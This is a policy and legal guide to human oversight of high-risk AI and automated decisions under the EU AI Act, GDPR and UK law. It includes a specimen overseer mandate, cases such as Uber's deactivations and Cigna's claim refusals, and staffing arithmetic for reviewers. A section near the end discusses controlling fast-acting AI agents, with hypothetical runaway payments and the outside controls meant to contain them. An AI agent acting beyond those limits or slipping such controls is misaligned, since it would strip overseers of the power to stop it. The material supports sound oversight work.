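The named person needs to be able to intervene in the system, as well as be reachable. The law firm Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT issues package of regulations* explains that companies have to define when and how people can intervene, and provide ways to interrupt the system and undo its actions. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines, with exceptions for serious harm such as loss of life.

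Publishing a name gives an affected person somewhere to complain, which an internal register like Australia's does not. It also exposes the named employee to abuse from people who blame them for a manager's decisions. An organisation outside Korea can get much of the benefit by publishing a job title and a monitored contact address, and keeping the names in an internal list.

### Two people for a biometric match

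The AI Act usually lets the deployer decide how many overseers to appoint. The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), as reproduced by the European Data Protection Supervisor, a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

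The word "separately" matters most. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, they will both confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and just agrees, the rate stays at one in ten. The real rate will usually fall between the two, because both people look at the same blurred picture and the same resemblance may fool them both. A deployer can at least hide the first answer until the second person has recorded theirs.

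The Act's preamble makes the rule easier to follow. The two people may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator. Automatic records of the two checks in the system's logs could be enough evidence.

The two-person requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It applies where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, so a police force cannot exempt itself. The exception covers some of the settings where a false match can do the most damage, such as an arrest or a refusal at the border. On its slide, the European Data Protection Supervisor put "[???!!!]" after the word "disproportionate". Where a law removes the second check, the other oversight requirements of Article 14 still apply.

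### A single name or a committee

The case for naming one person is that everyone knows whom to call and who is accountable. A committee that meets monthly cannot stop a triage tool that fails overnight. Its members may each assume that another has read the technical report. If a decision turns out badly, the minutes may show only that the committee "noted" the risk.

But one person rarely understands the medicine, the software and the law equally well. They also take holidays, fall ill and resign. An overseer working alone may find it hard to resist a chief executive who wants the system switched back on, whereas a committee can share that pressure.

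The US memorandum combines a board with a single responsible official. Each large agency has an AI governance board, chaired at deputy secretary level with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Its members cover areas such as cybersecurity, budget, law and civil rights. One official accepts the risk of a high-impact system and signs for it. Australia is adding a central AI Review Committee for high-risk uses, according to IT Brief Australia, while each use keeps its own accountable officer.

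Australian agencies may also make the chair of a body their accountable official. This makes one named person answerable for a committee's decisions, but it is fair only if the chair has the final decision. A chair who can be outvoted might have to answer for a choice they opposed.

For most organisations, a committee should advise on which systems to use and examine results over time, and one person should hold the power to act at any time. A deputy with the same training, access and written authority can cover that person's absences better than a committee can, provided that the overseer and deputy both know when the role passes from one to the other.

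### A sample division of roles

The table shows how a hospital might divide the work for a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A bank could use the same structure for a lending model, with the head of lending as accountable owner, experienced credit officers as overseers and a risk analyst looking for patterns.

| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for | What they should not do |
|---|---|---|---|
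| Accountable owner | Medical director | Choosing the tool, approving its settings and providing enough trained overseers | Leave the role vacant during leave |
| Designated overseer | Senior triage nurse on duty, named on the rota | Watching the rankings, overriding wrong ones and stopping the tool if necessary | End a shift without handing over |
| Deputy overseer | Emergency doctor on duty, named on the rota | The same tasks when the nurse is unavailable | Assume that the nurse is still in charge after a handover |
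| Pattern reviewer | Clinical data analyst | Comparing rankings with what happened to patients, and reporting trends to the owner | Rely only on the supplier's figures |
| DPO | Independent employee or outside adviser | Advising on the impact assessment and checking that overseers have proper training | Choose the tool, set its thresholds or review its rankings |
| AI committee | Clinical, technical, legal and patient representatives | Advising the owner before launch and after serious incidents | Require a meeting before an emergency stop |
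| Supplier contact | Named engineer at the provider | Explaining faults and telling the hospital about updates | Act as the hospital's overseer |

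## Writing the overseer's duties and powers

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires a deployer to ensure that its overseer has competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not require a written mandate, but a deployer with nothing in writing will struggle to show that its overseer has any of these. A caseworker who wants to stop a system also needs a document to show a colleague who doubts her authority to do so.

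A mandate should state who holds the role and during which hours, what that person may do without asking permission, and whom they must tell. It should also cover their training, information, records, deputy and protection from reprisal. Only some of these items come directly from the Act, and the specimen mandate below gives the source of each. The European Commission plans further guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers (*Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026), so early mandates will probably need revision.

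### What the provider builds and the deployer organises

Article 14 binds the provider of a high-risk system. In the text published by the European Commission, Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Whoever drafts the mandate should start from the measures the provider has identified, because Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their resources to carry them out.

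Overseers need to know what a system does badly in order to understand and monitor it. The provider has to make anomalies detectable and explain the system's weaknesses, and the deployer has to make sure that the overseer learns about them. If a supplier knows that its fraud score mixes up people with the same name, the caseworker should hear this before her first shift. She should not count on the system to warn her. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on, unless its designers gave it a way to hand the case to a person.

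Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A provider can help by displaying a confidence level for each output. The Act requires only awareness, so a deployer that wants its staff to resist the bias has to arrange suitable training and working conditions itself.

The third ability, correct interpretation, is harder than it sounds. A fraud score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of fraud, or that the claimant scored higher than 80% of other claimants. Suppose it means the latter and one claim in a hundred is fraudulent. Even if every fraudulent claim scored above 80, 19 out of 20 claimants with scores that high would be honest. The provider should explain what the score means, and the deployer should check that the overseer can explain it back.

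Article 14(4)(d) covers the power to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The provider can supply an override button, but the deployer has to give the overseer permission to use it. Reversing an output may also require access to other software. A caseworker who rejects a score after the office has suspended a payment needs to be able to restore the payment in a system that the score's supplier does not control.

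Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state depends on the workplace. In the benefits office, scoring stops and payments continue. In a hospital, nurses go back to ranking patients themselves, which works only if enough of them are on duty and still know how.

### The deployer's running duties

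Article 26 also sets out what the deployer must do while it uses the system, although the overseer may do much of the work.

The deployer must take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions set a minimum score for investigating a claimant, an office that lowers that score to catch more fraud breaks this duty, even if a caseworker reads every file. The deployer must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls the data. The benefits office controls its own claimant records, so it is responsible for the merged records. It does not control the data the supplier used to train the model.

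The deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. Two kinds of event require more than this, according to the text of Article 26 published by the European Commission:

- If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act), without undue delay.
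- If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It can also be a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A fraud score that discriminates against an ethnic group could therefore count, even if nobody is physically hurt.

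The threshold for suspension is low, since "reason to consider" requires much less than proof. A mandate should let the overseer suspend the system on reasonable suspicion and leave the investigation and legal notices to others. Otherwise the system may keep producing scores for days while the office establishes whether there is a fault.

Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law provides differently. Six months may be too short if a claimant can appeal after that, but data protection law also limits how long the office may keep personal data. If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the contract should guarantee access to them.

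The remaining duties suit the accountable owner better than the overseer. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. Public authorities must check that the EU database lists the system, and may not use an unlisted one.

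Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law, but they still need to assign human oversight.

### Recording oversight in impact assessments

A data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR must describe the measures the controller plans to take against the risks of its processing. Human oversight belongs among those measures. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26(9) of the AI Act will require deployers to use the provider's instructions and other information in this assessment.

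Article 27 also requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, if they use an Annex III system outside critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The benefits office needs this assessment. A private manufacturer that uses AI to rank CVs does not, but it will usually need a data protection impact assessment.

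The fundamental rights assessment must describe how the deployer implements human oversight according to the instructions for use. It must also set out what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which can later compare the description with what happened. If the arrangements change, the deployer must update the assessment. An office can avoid amending the assessment whenever someone resigns by listing posts there and keeping the names in its rota.

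The 2026 amendments to the AI Act made it easier for deployers to do the data protection and fundamental rights assessments together. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, or copy them into it. They can therefore use one accurate description of oversight in both, with the overseer's mandate attached.

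### Training after the change to Article 4

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 originally bound companies only "to their best extent", and the 2026 amendments softened it. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed to lift the duty from companies and have public authorities encourage literacy instead. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board asked for employers to keep the duty.

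The final text is a compromise that keeps the duty but does not require companies to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the agreement, describes this as a binding obligation of means, so an employer must make a real effort but need not achieve a set result.

This change keeps the standard for overseers of high-risk systems the same. Article 26(2) still requires them to have the necessary competence and training, and the Commission's original proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, also left the training obligations of high-risk deployers in place. A general chatbot course may satisfy Article 4 for most staff, but it would not teach a caseworker how this particular fraud score fails.

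Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that Article 4 requires neither a certificate nor an AI officer. It recommends recording the type, content and length of any training and who took part, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. It also suggests training in stages, starting with the basics of data and AI and ending with material for specific roles, which is the stage an overseer needs most.

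### The EDPS checklist

In May 2026 the EDPS published a more detailed guide, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, which have their own data protection regulation, and the EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance. Other organisations can still use it to find gaps.

The first nine topics in the table apply to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals. The last six apply where operators have authority to intervene. The right-hand column shows where an organisation could put each topic, since a mandate that included them all would be too long to use.

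| Topic | What the checklist asks for | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A documented framework of roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures | Internal policy |
| Training | Compulsory induction on capabilities, limits and possible failures; exercises using known failures; ethical decision-making; automation bias | Mandate |
| Accountability | Analysis of root causes after failures; a review of oversight after each system update; audit trails or decision logs; lessons that lead to new safeguards and training | Internal policy |
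| Engagement | Indicators such as error detection and override frequency; a measure of how oversight affects the quality of decisions; regular reports to management; training for top managers | Owner's duties |
| Explainability | Plain-language summaries of the system's logic or reasons; decisions that staff can trace to their grounds; confidence scores | Purchase contract |
| Four eyes | Independent oversight by more than one person for high-impact decisions; escalation and a tie-breaker for disagreements; a record of how often operators agree | Mandate and internal policy |
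| Feedback | Accessible appeals for affected people; use of feedback in retraining or updates | Internal policy |
| Expertise | An up-to-date list of the competences that each role needs | Recruitment |
| Critical awareness | Periodic tests of operators' decisions without the system; rotation between tasks | Test plan and rota |
| Authorisation | Clear, documented tasks that operators know about; an explicit power to override; power to halt the whole system without reprisal | Mandate |
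| Time for review | A maximum workload per shift; no other tasks during oversight; "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions | Rota |
| Interface | Usability and accessibility tests with representative operators; measured reaction times; accessible override controls; masking of unnecessary sensitive data | Purchase contract |
| Auditing | Records and analysis of all overrides; an independent outside audit that includes the operators' roles; regular internal audits of decision logs | Owner's duties |
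| Vigilance | Regular planted anomalies, where these do no harm; records of operators' accuracy and speed | Test plan |
| Sampling | Analysis of a defined share of logs, for example 10%, with different types of outcome | Test plan |

The checklist's escalation procedure covers disagreements between two overseers and disagreements between a human and a "high-confidence" system. If the office interprets this to mean that a caseworker must persuade her manager before she can reject a confident score, she has lost the power to override. A better rule is that her decision takes effect immediately and a manager may review it afterwards.

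The ban on other tasks during oversight is more practical when read as a requirement for protected time, so that a caseworker does not answer the telephone while she checks scores. Otherwise, it could seem to exclude front-line experts, who usually make the best overseers.

The EDPS warns that oversight is not a "silver bullet". It says that if a system needs frequent intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the organisation should not put it into production until the risks have been dealt with. A mandate should therefore require the overseer to report repeated corrections, so the owner can see when staff are compensating for a poor product.

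### A specimen mandate

The specimen below is for the overseer of the fraud score in the benefits office. Its times and periods are only examples. Where the source is "good practice", neither the Act nor the checklist has a specific rule.

The Act does not define the "support" that an overseer must have, but the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a useful comparison. It covers companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. Under the code, these companies should give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, computing resources, and access to information and knowledge. The code does not apply to a benefits office, but a caseworker without access to claimants' records lacks support in much the same sense.

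| Clause | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You oversee the fraud-scoring system on weekdays from 8:00 to 16:00. The rota names you and your deputy. The head of the office remains accountable for the system. | Article 26(2) |
| Override | You may disregard or reverse any score, and restore any payment that staff suspended because of it. Your decision takes effect immediately. Record a short reason. | Article 14(4)(d); checklist, authorisation |
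| Stop | If you suspect a fault that affects more than one case, you may stop all use of the scores without asking anyone. The IT desk must switch the system off within 15 minutes of your call. Payments then continue as normal. | Articles 14(4)(e) and 26(5); checklist, authorisation |
| Escalation | Tell the head of the office about a stop within an hour. If you cannot reach them, or they disagree with you, call the regional director. The system stays off until one of them authorises a restart in writing and gives reasons. The legal team notifies the supplier and the authorities. | Article 26(5); checklist, governance and four eyes |
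| Information and support | You have access to the full claimant file, the reasons for each score, the supplier's instructions and a named engineer at the supplier. You have protected time for oversight every morning. | Articles 14(4)(a), 14(4)(c) and 26(2); checklist, explainability and time |
| Training | Before your first shift, you complete training on the system's known faults, the meaning of its scores and automation bias, and you practise a stop. You train again every year and after each major update. The office records the date, content and length. | Articles 4 and 26(2); checklist, training |
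| Deputy | Your deputy has the same training, access and powers. You both sign the rota when the role passes between you. | Article 26(2) for the deputy's qualifications; good practice for the handover |
| Records | You log every override and stop, and report repeated faults to the head of the office each month. The office keeps the system's own logs for at least six months. | Article 26(6); checklist, auditing |
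| Protection | The office will not discipline you, mark down your appraisal or end your contract because you overrode or stopped the system in good faith, even if the system proves to have been right. You may take a complaint about reprisal directly to the regional director. | Checklist, authorisation; good practice for the complaint route |
| Review | The head of the office reviews this mandate every year, and whenever the system or its purpose changes. You both sign and date each version. | Article 27(2) for the impact assessment; checklist, accountability |

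The EDPS observes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they worry about what will happen if its recommendation later turns out to be correct. The words "even if the system proves to have been right" address that worry, which would remain if the promise covered only correct overrides.

A private company can copy most of these clauses, but should reconsider what happens after the overseer stops a system. Continuing payments is safe for claimants and usually affordable for a public office, but a bank that stops a tool for detecting forged documents might prefer to hold new loans until staff can check them.

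### Signs of a weak mandate

The clearest sign that an overseer is only an observer is the lack of any power to stop the system. A mandate might say only that the overseer "monitors performance and raises concerns". In 2020, the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

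An overseer may also have a stop power that she cannot use in practice. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises buyers to ask who may pause a system and how quickly they can do it. An organisation can find out by running a drill outside working hours. If the overseer has to wait for an administrator who is on holiday, the mandate needs to name another contact or give her a way to stop the system herself.

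DLA Piper also notes that some organisations demand more justification for disagreeing with a system than for agreeing with it. If a caseworker must write a page of reasons to release a payment but can suspend it with a single click, the form undermines the power her mandate gives her. The two decisions should take about the same effort.

Missing training records are another warning sign, because without them the office cannot show that the overseer knew what to do. Training matters most in emergencies. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automated system pushed the aircraft's nose down. The EDPS attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding it partly to inadequate training and limited information about the system.

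Some mandates name a department, such as "Compliance", instead of a person. Anyone can check for this problem by calling at a random time and asking who is overseeing the system now. If the answer takes more than a few minutes, nobody is likely to stop the system quickly.

### When an agent acts faster than a person can review

The specimen assumes that an overseer can look at a score before it does much harm. An AI agent may act too quickly for this. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour, ten people would have to work continuously to give each action one minute. Watching the agent and stopping it when something goes wrong may also be too slow. If an agent wrongly pays a €500 invoice every second and the overseer stops it after five minutes, the organisation loses €150,000. An automatic daily limit of €10,000 would have stopped the agent after 20 payments.

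In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should do more of the oversight before an agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she gains little from having the agent. If she only looks at overall patterns later, she may not notice harm until it has happened. For example, the agent might decline many meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full diary, but she would object if most of the people turned away over a week were students who need supervision.

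One proposal is for the person in charge to write a *normative agenda*, a documented statement of the conditions under which the agent works. It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values and commitments it should take into account, and the events that require it to hand control back to a person. After each period of work, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. For the research group, a revised agenda might give supervising students priority over press interviews and require the agent to ask before it declines a third student in a week.

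An organisation could attach such an agenda to the overseer's mandate. The accountable owner would approve the agent's purposes and limits, and the overseer would inspect the agent's work and handle the cases it hands back. Limits on totals matter as much as limits on single actions, because an agent barred from paying more than €1,000 at a time could still make hundreds of smaller payments.

Enforcement is the weak point because, as Baum and colleagues accept, an agenda has no effect unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to it. They describe three kinds of mechanism: training that shapes the agent's own behaviour, restrictions inside the system, and outside controls such as network limits and automatic alarms. For spending money or deleting data, the outside controls deserve the most trust, because they work even if the agent misreads its instructions or doesn't notice that a case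 is unusual.

Nobody can foresee every situation, as Baum and colleagues accept. They propose revising the agenda repeatedly, but the first mistake may be irreversible, such as sending a confidential manuscript to a journalist. Irreversible actions should still need a person's approval. They also discuss the danger that a detailed agenda gives its author an illusion of control. Their case is philosophical, so organisations still need trials to find out whether people who write such agendas prevent more harm.

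Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as an addition to intervention while the agent runs. It does not replace the powers in Article 14(4), so an overseer of a high-risk agent must still be able to override and stop the agent. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's level of autonomy, so a provider that lets its agent do more without approval should expect to build stronger controls.

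An employer that turns a general-purpose assistant into an agent for sifting CVs may itself be the provider, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). It would then have to build the stop function and the other oversight measures. Article 25 requires the original supplier to help with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless the supplier clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer should check for such a statement before building the agent.

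## Making the review of individual decisions meaningful

A caseworker with a good written mandate can still approve forty benefit suspensions in a morning without opening a file. Her approvals would not count as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the suspensions would be solely automated decisions and the benefits office would need one of the article's exceptions to justify them. Article 22 does not apply if she weighs each case and can change the result. The office therefore has to find out what she does with each file and be able to prove it.

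### The European test

Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on Article 22 in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats their warning that a controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Routinely applying automatically generated profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

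The AEPD turns this into points that an organisation can check, one of which is authority. For example, a prison officer may handle a parole report that includes a predicted risk of reoffending, but the officer's part adds no human involvement because the officer cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision.

Reviewers also need independence. Staff may hesitate to question a system that their employer has paid a lot for. Some employers limit how many decisions a reviewer may dispute each month, so a reviewer who reaches the limit on the 20th can only approve decisions until the month ends.

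Reviewers also need the means to act before the decision takes effect. A review after take-off does not help a passenger whom software has barred from the flight. Reviewers need enough time as well. The AEPD imagines someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day.

A doctor with full authority still fails this test if they have no time to review the file, or have plenty of time but never open it. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a company that only sells scores also has a reason to ask how its clients review them.

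### Articles 22A to 22D in the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A puts the regulators' test into the statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they rely on special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Article 22C lists the safeguards that organisations must provide, and Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

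The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, published draft guidance on these articles in March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator expects the human reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
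- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. Designing the system or entering data into it does not count as involvement in its decisions. The organisation should also record how the human took part.

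The ICO gives the example of an HR manager who issues a warning for lateness after reviewing data from the clocking-in system, which counts as meaningful involvement. A bank that raises credit limits automatically, and has someone look at a case only if the customer challenges it, is making solely automated decisions. If software in the benefits office suspended payments overnight and a caseworker checked them in the morning, the suspensions would also be solely automated decisions, however carefully she checked.

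Some automatic outcomes do not count as decisions under the draft. When a shop has decided which payment cards to accept, for example, its till only applies that rule. The ICO treats a screening question about the right to work in the same way, because the software does not evaluate the applicant. An organisation can therefore reduce the number of cases that need a reviewer by writing plain rules for the simple ones, provided the rules are fixed and do not depend on a score.

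The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November, still describes the guidance as "forthcoming". The previous version remains available until the final one is published, and the new guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). An organisation can reasonably design its reviews around the draft, since the ICO already insisted under the old law that human involvement must be active.

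### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired* alongside the draft. More than 30 employers that use automated recruitment spoke to the ICO voluntarily for the report between March 2025 and January 2026. These conversations were not an audit, but the ICO concluded that many of the employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

Most of these employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, they typically required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

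In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and also shows the manager the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. One hiring round can therefore include some decisions that are solely automated and others that are not, and rejected candidates are the least likely to have had a human consider their application.

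The ICO does not say how many employers fell short, and it examined processes, not what happened to candidates. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than others, so practice elsewhere could be worse. This possibility gets some support from a survey the ICO cites, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

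The findings also cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Only 1% of UK businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024. According to the assessment, this low figure suggests that many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment evidence suggests another explanation, that businesses call their systems "decision support" without examining what the humans do.

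Proper review takes time, which gives employers a reason to rush it. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending nine minutes on each would take 1,500 hours, or more than ten people working full-time for a month. The ICO accepts that employers buy these tools to save labour, so it lets them either review every candidate properly or automate openly and provide the safeguards.

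There is a good argument for automating openly. Schwemer and Koivisto, writing on Verfassungsblog, criticise the assumption that a human always improves a decision, since it can protect flawed practices merely because people carry them out. A job candidate who knows that software rejected her and can demand a review may be better off than one whose rejection a manager supposedly considered. But this depends on her knowing that the decision was automated and asking for a review. Most employers in the ICO's study had not told candidates about solely automated decisions, because they did not think they were making any.

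An employer in the EU has less freedom to choose. It still needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, and a job applicant who fears losing out on the job can hardly consent freely.

### What Uber could not show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three related cases on the same day in April 2023, all brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The court closely examined one company's human reviewers.

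In the case about dismissals, Uber had closed the accounts of drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees in a specialist risk team investigated such cases, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account permanently. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted this as real human involvement.

The Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had described a procedure, but it had not established the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, or what they had done in these drivers' cases that could have changed the result. The drivers had received standard messages with little detail about what they had allegedly done wrong.

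A second reviewer is no safeguard if the company cannot say what either reviewer looked at. Uber relied on its human review and had the records, but could not substantiate the review. That was enough for the court, which did not need to find that the staff had been careless.

The Ola case concerned issues other than dismissals, including money that Ola deducted from drivers' pay for rides its system classed as invalid. Ola had no human review of these deductions, and the Dutch courts treated them as solely automated decisions with significant effects. The Court of Appeal ordered both companies to tell drivers more about how such decisions worked.

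In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty under European privacy law.

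The Dutch regulator investigated Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and could permanently deactivate them if their ratings stayed low. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no human reviewed these deactivations. Uber has appealed.

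An organisation that wants to avoid Uber's position needs a record of each review, which can be short but must be written at the time. For the merged file in the benefits office, the caseworker might write: "Opened identity documents and claim history. Two dates of birth. Second set of earnings belongs to another person. Payment continues." The note shows what she looked at and why she disagreed with the score. A log with only her name, a time and the word "approved" would be as weak as Uber's evidence. The office should keep the same kind of note when she agrees with the system, because those are the decisions a claimant will challenge.

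### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per case

Sometimes the time reviewers spend is enough to show that a review is not meaningful. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported on a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether each claim was for a test or treatment that Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the software passed the claim to a doctor to refuse. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

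That comes to about 100 hours for all the refusals. Doctors signed them in batches, so the average does not mean that a doctor glanced at every claim for a second. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they could submit 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software and not AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the reviews took place after patients had been treated. None of this explains what the doctors contributed. If matching codes is enough to decide a claim, Cigna could have said openly that software decides it.

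Patients in California sued in July 2023, arguing that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and that PxDx had taken over this decision. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. The judge ruled only on whether the complaint was legally sufficient, not on whether the doctors had acted as ProPublica described.

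The GDPR does not govern American insurance claims, but a European regulator who saw a review time of 1.2 seconds in an insurer's logs would have little need to check the doctors' qualifications before concluding that the review was not meaningful.

### How many reviewers it takes

An organisation can work out before launch whether its reviewers will have enough time. It needs to know how many cases to expect, how many minutes a proper review takes and how many hours staff have available.

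Suppose a system makes 12,000 recommendations a month and the organisation has three reviewers, who each work 7 hours a day for 21 days a month. Each reviewer has 21 × 7 × 60 = 8,820 minutes a month, so the three have 26,460 minutes, or about 2.2 minutes per recommendation.

Whether 2.2 minutes is enough depends on the work. The organisation can find out by timing experienced staff as they review about 50 typical cases without time pressure. If a proper review takes 9 minutes, 12,000 cases need 108,000 minutes. At 8,820 minutes per reviewer, that is the work of 12.2 people, so the organisation needs 13 reviewers.

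Few managers will welcome a request for ten more staff, so a common compromise is to review only the adverse outcomes, such as refusals and suspensions. Reviewing 2,000 of these would take 18,000 minutes, just over two reviewers' time, so the existing three could do it.

| What people review | Cases a month | Minutes per case | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recommendation, with current staff | 12,000 | 2.2 | 3 |
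| Every recommendation, properly | 12,000 | 9 | 13 |
| Adverse outcomes only, properly | 2,000 | 9 | 3 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume seven hours of review a day, with no time lost to breaks, meetings or sick leave. At five and a half hours a day, the full check needs 16 people, while three are still enough for the adverse outcomes.

If the organisation reviews only adverse outcomes, the other 10,000 decisions become solely automated. Many will still have legal or similarly significant effects, since granting a benefit changes a person's legal position just as refusing it does. The general test for employers, banks and benefits offices is not limited to adverse effects, unlike the UK rules for the police in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. An EU organisation that stops reviewing favourable decisions therefore needs an Article 22 exception for them, and a British one needs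 to provide the safeguards.

It also misses errors in people's favour, such as low scores for fraudulent claims. A bank will approve some loans that borrowers cannot repay, and those borrowers would have been better off if refused.

Reviewers who see only refused applicants also cannot tell whether the system accepted others with the same income and history. Such comparisons often reveal unequal treatment.

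It can also be hard to tell which decisions are adverse. A claimant who receives €300 a month instead of €400 has a complaint, even if the software records the outcome as an award. In recruitment, adverse decisions cannot be separated from favourable ones, because a wrongly high score for one candidate pushes another off the shortlist. Reviewing only the lowest-scoring candidates would not reveal who had unfairly taken their places.

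On the original figures, the three reviewers would have 8,460 minutes left, enough to check 940 of the favourable outcomes. They should pick these at random. Reviewers can use the sample to look for patterns of error and to compare with refusals, but under the ICO's draft the remaining 9,060 decisions would still lack human involvement.

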